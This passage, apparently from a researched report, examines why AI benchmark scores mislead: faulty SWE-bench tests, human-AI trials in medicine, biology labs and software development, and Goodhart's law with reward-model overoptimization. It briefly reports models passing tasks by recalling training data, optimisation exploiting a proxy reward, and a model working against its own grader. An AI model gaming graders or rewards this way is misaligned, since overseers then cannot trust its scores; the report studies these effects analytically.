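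The example also shows why the 19.8% is open to argument. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention passwords that aren't strings. One engineer could reasonably say that the 25 patches contain a bug a careful programmer would have avoided, while another could say that the new test enforces an unstated requirement. Yu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by loosening tests that were too closely tied to the human fix, but language models made many of those judgements. Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but it also increases the risk of rejecting correct ones.

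### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to remove tasks whose tests rejected valid solutions, but its February 2026 audit found that many remained. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

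The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests start.

In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the task description did not mention. For example, a developer had fixed three faults in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library, in a single pull request. The benchmark's task description covers only one of these faults, but its tests check all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described fault and still fail the tests. The remaining 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

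The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. The model o3 consistently solved the tasks outside the audit, so their tests accept at least one natural solution, though they could still reject others. Epoch AI had previously put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which left little room for gains from better engineering. A model could still score higher by guessing the unstated details or recalling them from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for.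 GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Since some of the benchmark was in models' training data, a pass on such a task may reflect knowledge of the project's history.

METR's study seems at first to contradict OpenAI's audit. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). When METR corrected its main results for this error rate, they hardly changed.

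Much of the difference comes from how the two organisations chose their samples. OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. METR's 31 patches were not a random sample. They came from a pilot and a later check, and covered only three projects, which did not include pylint or SymPy. Even if the 27 issues had been a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

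The reviewers were also answering different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task had faulty tests or a faulty description, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch. A faulty test may reject a patch that a maintainer would also reject for other reasons. The maintainers requested changes to almost a third of the human fixes, so they would probably have rejected some AI patches that the tests had wrongly failed. METR's 3.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many tasks have faulty tests, and OpenAI's 59.4% is a poor estimate of how many failed patches maintainers would have merged.

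### The replacement had the same faults

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that requires larger code changes and covers several programming languages. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. One task was to let users of a forum register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task had a test that required a wrong answer, so a correct solution would fail. The project had once implemented "is not one of" so that it behaved exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the tests from before the project corrected the mistake.

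Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed those tasks twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its code repository and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

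As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests were too strict and some descriptions omitted things that the tests required. Other descriptions misled the model about what it should do. Some tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Both figures may be too low, because the filter drew on records of failed attempts and a test that is too lenient produces few of those.

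OpenAI has an interest in blaming failures on the test, since that makes its own models look better. But others have reached similar conclusions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Datacurve also had an interest, since it was promoting a rival benchmark. The earlier audit was by someone with no obvious stake like these, who had already rejected the benchmark while OpenAI was still recommending it.

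OpenAI counts broken tasks, while Datacurve counts wrong verdicts, so their percentages measure different things. A broken task can still give the right verdict on many patches. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have a better grader. Yu and colleagues tried their method on 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro and strengthened the tests about as often as on SWE-bench Verified.

### How the two errors combine

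False passes raise a score and false failures lower it. A benchmark can have many of both, and the effect on the score depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model produces *c* correct patches in 100 tasks. If *p* is the share of wrong patches that pass and *f* is the share of correct patches that fail, then

score = *c* × (1 − *f*) + (100 − *c*) × *p*

The table uses invented error rates of 20% for both *p* and *f*.

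| Correct patches in 100 tasks | Lost to false failures | Gained from false passes | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4 | +16 | 32 |
| 50 | −10 | +10 | 50 |
| 90 | −18 | +2 | 74 |

The grader gives 20 wrong verdicts in every row. For the middle model, the errors cancel out and the score is right. The weak model gets 12 points too many because it produces many wrong patches and the grader accepts some of them. The strong model gets 16 points too few. The weak and strong models differ by 70 points in ability but only 42 in score, so a faulty grader can make progress look slower than it is.

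Correcting only one of the errors can make a score less accurate. If better tests caught all the false passes in the table but left the false failures, the middle model's score would fall from 50 to 40, further from its true score. The 62.2% that Yu and colleagues report for the leading system has the same problem. They retested only patches that had already passed, so they could remove false passes but could not restore correct patches that the original tests had rejected. The system's true score could be higher than 62.2%, even if all the new tests are fair.

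In practice, a grader's error rates also differ between models. A strong model's mistakes may be subtler than a weak one's and harder for a test to catch, and a model that has memorized a project's history will have fewer correct solutions rejected. Yu and colleagues retested five leading systems, and the scores of the top four fell by 12.0 to 16.6 points. Drops that differ by up to 4.6 points can reverse the order of systems whose original scores were only a point or two apart.

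### Grading for what maintainers want

One response is to include more of a maintainer's judgement in the grader. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describe a benchmark that does this in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks, drawing on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each.

Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are "blockers", meaning faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Several of the checks address problems that METR and OpenAI found:

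- To check the tests that a model has written, the grader runs them on the old code, where they should fail.
- To avoid rejecting a correct patch over a function name, a language model adapts the benchmark's tests to the names that the patch uses.
- To judge readability and style, a language model compares the patch with written instructions from the maintainer.

The task authors also test their own graders by writing a deliberately bad solution to see whether it passes and an unusual but valid one to see whether it fails.

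When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These are averages of weighted scores, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. Cognition reports that share separately, while Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows only the weighted score. Cognition claims a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but this is hard for outsiders to check because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

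One of Cognition's examples shows how hard it is to turn a maintainer's judgement into a rule. The task is to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because the two parts of a warning would go to different places if somebody later changed where the function sends its output. The objection is sensible, but whether it should reduce the score to zero is a matter of opinion. METR's maintainers requested changes to 32% of the human fixes that their own projects had already merged.

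Maintainers also accept code that doesn't do what it should. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower on its main workload. The researchers also generated new tests for the affected code and found that 14 of the changes altered the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention.

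## What a test leaves out when people use the model

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark tests a model working alone on a task somebody else has prepared. In ordinary use, a person decides what to ask, judges the answer and acts on it, often inside an organisation with its own rules and delays. Researchers who measure results under those conditions often find much less benefit than benchmark scores suggest.

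### Three causes of a gap

People often conflate three explanations for why a high-scoring model turns out to be less useful than expected. The first is omission, where the test left out something the job requires, such as asking a patient the right question. Only omission makes the benchmark an invalid measure of its target. The second is poor elicitation, where users fail to draw out an ability the model has, perhaps because they phrase requests badly or ignore good answers. The third is slow adoption, where organisations haven't bought the model, given it access to their files or rearranged work around it.

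The causes have different remedies. Training users or improving the interface can fix poor elicitation without changing the model, and slow adoption can resolve with time. If the test omitted an ability that the model lacks, skilled users in a willing organisation will still get poor results.

Whether a failure counts as omission or poor elicitation can depend on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a patient with a severe headache doesn't mention a stiff neck, and the model gives the wrong advice. If the test is meant to measure medical knowledge, the patient failed to elicit it. If it is meant to measure how well the model helps the public, the model should have asked about other symptoms, and a test that lists them all omits that part of the job.

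To measure usefulness, researchers need to know how people would have done without the model. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the system. They note that the baseline can be the person's performance before using AI, which shows lasting change, or their unaided performance at the same time, which shows how much the model helps in the moment. The trials below use the second baseline, so they don't show whether people learn from a model or lose skills by relying on it. Mondal and Bhardwaj also collect 28 cases of systems that tested well but disappointed in use. These illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is, and some, such as a hospital alarm that missed 67% of sepsis cases, don't involve generative AI.

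Scores can drop even when no human user or organisation is involved. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to seven systems through both the API, which programmers and most benchmark builders use, and the ordinary chat website (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API.

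The prompts were the same, so users' skill cannot explain this gap. The usual test omits the chat product's hidden instructions and settings. However, companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers on their websites, so Wang and colleagues could not be sure they were comparing identical models. The gap is also small compared with the gaps that appear when the task changes or a person takes part.

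### Two measures of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, were both designed to measure economically valuable work, and were released within about a month of each other in autumn 2025. GPT-5 matched or beat a professional on 38.8% of GDPval's tasks, but produced acceptable work on only 4 of the 240 projects (1.7%) in the Remote Labor Index.

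Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) built GDPval from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, based on their own work, and supplied the files needed to do them. In a typical task, the model has to produce a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides that would take a professional about seven hours. Other experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human's, without knowing which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

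Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected the projects in the Remote Labor Index from freelancers who had already been paid to do them. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and product design. The average project had taken almost 29 hours, though half had taken 11.5 hours or less. Evaluators compare the model's work with the client's brief and the freelancer's work, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Common reasons for rejection were poor quality, missing parts and files that would not open.

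GDPval's tasks favour higher scores than the Remote Labor Index's because they are shorter and more of them end in documents of a kind that language models produce well. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require a model to operate specialist design software and check how a video or a three-dimensional object looks. The grading also favours higher scores on GDPval. Its graders choose between a model's work and a human's, so a model gets credit for a flawed report if the human's was no better. In the Remote Labor Index, one missing component can make an entire project unacceptable.

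In both tests, the model works from a written brief and can't question a client over several days. GDPval's instructions are particularly complete, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened them so that the model had to work out more of the context for itself.

Nobody has applied both acceptance rules to the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains. But neither test involves an ordinary user or a company deciding whether to adopt AI, so the gap between 38.8% and 1.7% comes from what the two tests include and how they grade it. The launch scores are no guide to what newer models can do, since OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They still show that "economically valuable work" is too broad a description to identify which jobs a score covers.

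### Medical advice in conversation

In medicine, researchers have compared the same models with and without a human user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to imagine facing the problem at home, name the conditions that might explain it, and choose what to do on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

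Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or what they already knew. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

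The transcripts show where the correct conditions were lost. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the three models gives this sequence:

full scenario given to the model: 95%

model mentions a relevant condition to the user: 69%

user names a relevant condition in the final answer: under 35%

So about 26 points were lost before the model had made a correct suggestion, and at least another 34 afterwards. Part of the early loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user began by giving only some of the relevant symptoms. In seven of those, the user added more later, sometimes because the model asked.

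Both the users and the models contributed to the later loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to pick the right one from a mostly wrong list. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

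The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Language models playing patients did better than real people, varied less and predicted the human results only weakly.

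Slow adoption can't explain these results, because everyone in the three AI groups had to use a model. The study therefore isolates what happens in the conversation, and the transcripts show failures by both users and models. Exam questions leave out this conversation, which matters for judging whether a chatbot will help the public. However, the participants weren't ill and relied on written scenarios, while someone with a real headache could describe it from experience. All three models also date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but their exam scores can't establish that, because high exam scores didn't predict the result here.

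### From virology questions to the laboratory bench

Written biology tests have a similar problem because they leave out practical work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that virologists run into in the laboratory. Götting and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. Such scores raised concern that a model could guide an untrained person through dangerous work with viruses.

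*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested that possibility with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material, including growing cells and copying DNA. Both groups had little laboratory experience, averaging less than 5 on a 30-point scale.

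The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core steps of the process. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The people with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without one.

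Only nine people completed the process, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit on its main outcome. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but they count against the idea that expert-level answers to written questions had turned novices into competent laboratory workers.

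Novices do much better with AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one task that involved writing code to work with DNA fragments, their average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which they scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without, but that difference was not statistically significant. Novices with access to models often scored nearly as well as the models alone, and sometimes better.

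Comparing the two biology studies gives some idea of why novices failed in the laboratory. If novices can get good answers from a model on written questions, poor elicitation is a less likely cause. Handling cells takes physical skill, and a beginner may not notice the mistakes they need to ask about. But the two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would add a group of laboratory novices whose questions to the model came from an experienced biologist watching them work. If that group did much better, poor elicitation would be a large part of the problem.

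### Experienced developers against the clock

The most extensive evidence is on software development, where results have changed as models have improved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen developers listed real issues in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 issues, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

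The study measured how long developers took to finish real work to the project's own standard, including changes after review. The developers expected AI to reduce this time by 24%, while experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. The issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had reduced the time by 20%.

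Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve well over half of SWE-bench Verified at the time, but this doesn't contradict the trial. A benchmark shows how often a model succeeds by itself. Whether it saves a particular person time also depends on how quickly that person could do the work and how long it takes to use and check the model. In the simplest case, a developer tries the model and starts again by hand if it fails. AI then saves time on average only if

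time spent using and checking the model < chance of success × time to do the task by hand

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, the model succeeds 40% of the time, and prompting, waiting and checking take half an hour. If the developer does the task by hand whenever the model fails, the average time with AI is 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 minutes, 10% longer than by hand. Someone who didn't know the code and needed three hours by hand would take 138 minutes with AI instead of 180. These numbers are invented, but the trial's evidence is consistent with this explanation. Developers lost more time on the issues they knew best, accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and said that AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

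The trial rules out lack of access as the explanation. Becker and colleagues considered their evidence unclear on whether poor elicitation, meaning a failure to get the models' best performance, was a cause. They gave developers basic training in Cursor and saw no clear improvement over the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with it, but they thought more computation or better prompting might have made the models more reliable. The code also had to satisfy the project's reviewers, and METR's later study of maintainers found that unit tests only partly capture that standard.

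In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI now reduced the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR doesn't trust those estimates, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate AI's benefit.

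Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR is therefore considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer works either with AI or without it throughout. Such trials would stop people from picking tasks, but those who dislike working without AI could still refuse to join.

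METR thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Newer models seem to have narrowed or reversed the gap that the first trial found, but developers had also gained experience with the tools, and the second trial can't separate the two causes.

Asking people directly avoids the selection problem but brings back the errors of judgement from the first trial. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

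### More code and few extra releases

Saving time on one task may not produce much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2025. It matched each with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, before most people used such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

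There were three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task on their own. The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting all three, with measures ordered from raw code to software that users can install.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
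| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Someone who used commits as a proxy for finished software would estimate a gain of 180%, when releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. Each stage needs the output of the previous one and also some human work, such as reviewing changes or preparing a release, and more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of the other. With the values that best fit their data on autocomplete, a standard formula for combining two such inputs gives

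output = (0.75 × *x*⁻³ + 0.25 × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the output of the previous stage and *h* is human effort, both as multiples of their old levels. If *h* stays at 1, output can never rise above 1.59, however large *x* becomes. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. Putting that into the formula predicts a 54% rise in files changed, and repeating the calculation up to the final stage predicts a 9% rise in releases. The observed rises were 51% and 10%. The formula does less well in between, predicting 19% more pull requests when the real figure was 11%, and the researchers themselves call the model highly stylised.

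These gains may differ from the result of METR's first trial partly because the two studies measured different things. METR timed tasks that developers had defined in advance, while the GitHub study counted commits, which can rise because people take on extra work or divide it differently. Many of the tools in the GitHub study were also newer, and the least active developers showed the largest percentage gains. Because developers chose whether to adopt the tools, part of the effect could come from people adopting them just as they became busier. To check this, the researchers looked at two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other was followed by a 23% rise, far below the 109% for agents that work alongside a developer.

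App store data comes closer to measuring what users get. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings went up from about 79% to 86%. The data don't show whether the extra apps are poor or whether good ones are struggling to get noticed.

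### Slow adoption or a poor measure

Every developer in the GitHub study had already adopted AI, but the people who reviewed, released and installed their software may have worked much as before. The small rise in releases could therefore be due to organisations adapting slowly, or to work that the models still cannot do.

Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why AI had not taken over email, when the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks and most emails take much less time to write. He accepted that people might be underusing AI but thought the models' limits mattered more. METR's tasks came mostly from software, so the time horizon might not apply to other work. Many jobs also need far more than 50% reliability. With β set to 1 in the time-horizon formula, a one-hour horizon at 50% success becomes about 36 seconds at 99%, although Ho warns that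 there is too little data to trust the estimate at that extreme.

His other explanation was missing context. To answer a message about a project, a model may need to know what two colleagues said over lunch and how much the sender wants the work. A benchmark task normally includes everything needed to solve it, so it doesn't test whether a model can find such information. An employer could record more meetings and give the model access to them, if staff accepted the loss of privacy. If the model then wrote good replies, the problem had been slow adoption. If it still overlooked the relevant conversation, it lacked an ability that the benchmark hadn't tested.

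Surveys of people who don't use AI provide weaker evidence. In one that Ho cites, 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools were not helpful, required or used in their jobs, while 14% said they didn't understand how to use them and 12% said they didn't trust them. This suggests that lack of skill is not the main barrier, but people who have never tried a tool may be poor judges of whether it would help. The most common answer also groups people who think the tools wouldn't help with people whose employers haven't introduced them.

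A better way to separate the causes is to check whether users get more from the same model over time. Demirer and colleagues could do this for people who adopted GitHub's autocomplete in mid-2022, because the underlying model did not change for the rest of the year. After an initial burst of activity, the tool's effect on their commits did not grow. Among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025, gains levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out.

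For writing code, then, better models seem to have mattered more than practice with the tools. But there is little to learn about using autocomplete, and half a year is a short time for a company to change how it reviews and releases software. Apps can also take time to find users, and the newest ones in the marketplace data had been available for only a few months, which may partly explain their low usage.

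## How selecting for a score separates it from its target

Near the end of a project, a developer usually has several versions of a new model that differ in their last stage of training, and must choose one to release. Benchmark scores are a convenient way to choose, but choosing by score usually makes the winner's score overstate its ability, even if every test is fair and no version has trained on any test items. In simple cases, a short formula gives the size of the overstatement.

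### The best of a hundred candidates

Suppose that each candidate's score is the sum of two parts:

score = target + error

The target is the ability the developer cares about. The error is everything else that moves the score, such as lucky guesses or a writing style that suits the grader. Assume that the target and the error are independent and normally distributed (in a bell curve) with a mean of zero, so zero represents the average candidate.

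A developer who sees only the score wants to know how much of it to credit to the target. To find out, look for a number *k* that makes the leftover, target − *k* × score, unrelated to the score. The covariance between the leftover and the score is

var(target) − *k* × (var(target) + var(error))

where "var" stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. The covariance is zero when *k* = var(target) ÷ (var(target) + var(error)). For normal distributions like these, zero covariance means independence, so the leftover averages zero at every score. The expected target is therefore *k* times the score:

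E[target | score] = score × var(target) ÷ (var(target) + var(error))

If the target and the error each have a variance of 1, half of any score comes from the target, on average. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. If the developer tests 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5, because the highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. About 1.8 of it comes from the target and the rest from error. If the error variance is 4 instead, the top score rises to about 5.6, but only a fifth of that, about 1.1, comes from the target.

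| Error variance | Expected top score of 100 | Target in that score | Error in that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The noisiest test produces the highest winning score, but the winner has the lowest target value. Still, choosing by score beats choosing at random in every row, because a random candidate has an expected target value of zero. Searching more candidates raises both the winner's target value and the amount by which its score overstates that value. With 1,000 candidates and equal variances, the top score is about 4.6 and the winner's target value is about 2.3.

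*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, suggests that this is the easiest kind of proxy failure to overcome, because one can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score, as in the formula above. If every candidate's score is equally noisy, the discount doesn't change the ranking, so it corrects the developer's estimate of the winner's ability but doesn't help them find a better candidate. Calculating the discount also requires an estimate of the error variance, which most benchmark papers don't give.

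The result also depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same sum of target and error with other distributions. If very large errors are rare but much more common than very large values of the target, the highest scores consist mostly of error. With power-law error of this kind, score and target can even become negatively correlated among the top candidates. A bug that makes a grader pass every answer would be an error of this sort, since a weak model that triggered it would outscore every model that didn't.

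### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began in 1975 as a remark about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can lose its value once people optimise it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The best-of-100 example is regressional because choosing a high score also means choosing a high error. On a benchmark, the error may just be variation between runs. If a lab tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score by about one point, the best of the 20 will score almost two points too high on average.

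In the extremal form, selection pushes candidates into a range where the usual relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. The relationship may have been an approximation that worked only for ordinary cases, or different causes may operate at the extremes. Scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to have reached such a range at around 80%. Below that, a higher score mostly meant that a model could fix more bugs, but OpenAI's audit suggests that further gains increasingly required a model to guess or remember details that only the tests contained.

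The causal form occurs when someone intervenes because of a correlation and the intervention changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which makes results on two tests less closely related than before. Similarly, models that are good at mathematics may also be good at giving answers in the format that a grading program expects. A developer could then raise a weak model's score by teaching it the format, without improving its mathematics.

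In the adversarial form, other people with their own goals respond to the measure. The best-known example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them to collect it. Leaderboard organisers want to find the best models, but each developer wants to come top, and a developer who can enter 30 versions has an advantage unrelated to the quality of any of them. A model can also work against its own grader, which is a separate problem from how people choose among models.

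The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional form belongs on the list. It argues that any imperfect measure leaves some error, while Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection has some force. In the best-of-100 example, the formula holds equally well before and after the selection, so the developer could have worked out the disappointment in advance. Extremal failures are much harder to predict, because data from the ordinary range may give no warning of them.

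### When more optimisation makes the result worse

If regressional error were the only problem, a higher score would always mean a higher expected target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a proxy can fail more badly. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots because asking people about every answer would be too expensive.

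The cost of asking people also makes it hard to measure how far a chatbot optimised against a reward model departs from what people prefer. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Then they optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

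They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores update the language model's weights. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

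Here *d* measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constants α and β, which differ between the two methods, set how fast the gold score rises at first and how strongly it later falls. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The improvement is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-*n*, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

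Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per question, then found that it still held for up to 60,000. That is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They attribute most of the decline to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are better on average in the training data, a proxy learns to give them higher scores, even after extra words have stopped helping.

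The gold score declined more slowly with larger reward models, and more training data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from the process, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early.

These experiments used models from 2022, and the gold model was a stand-in for human judgement, so the fitted constants are of little use today, but the general shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied newer methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged the answers, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting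 for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

A public benchmark has no gold model, so a developer who keeps choosing the version with the best score can't tell from the score alone whether the target ability is still improving. Checking that would require a separate measure of the ability, such as the maintainers' reviews that METR collected.

### Effort moves towards what counts

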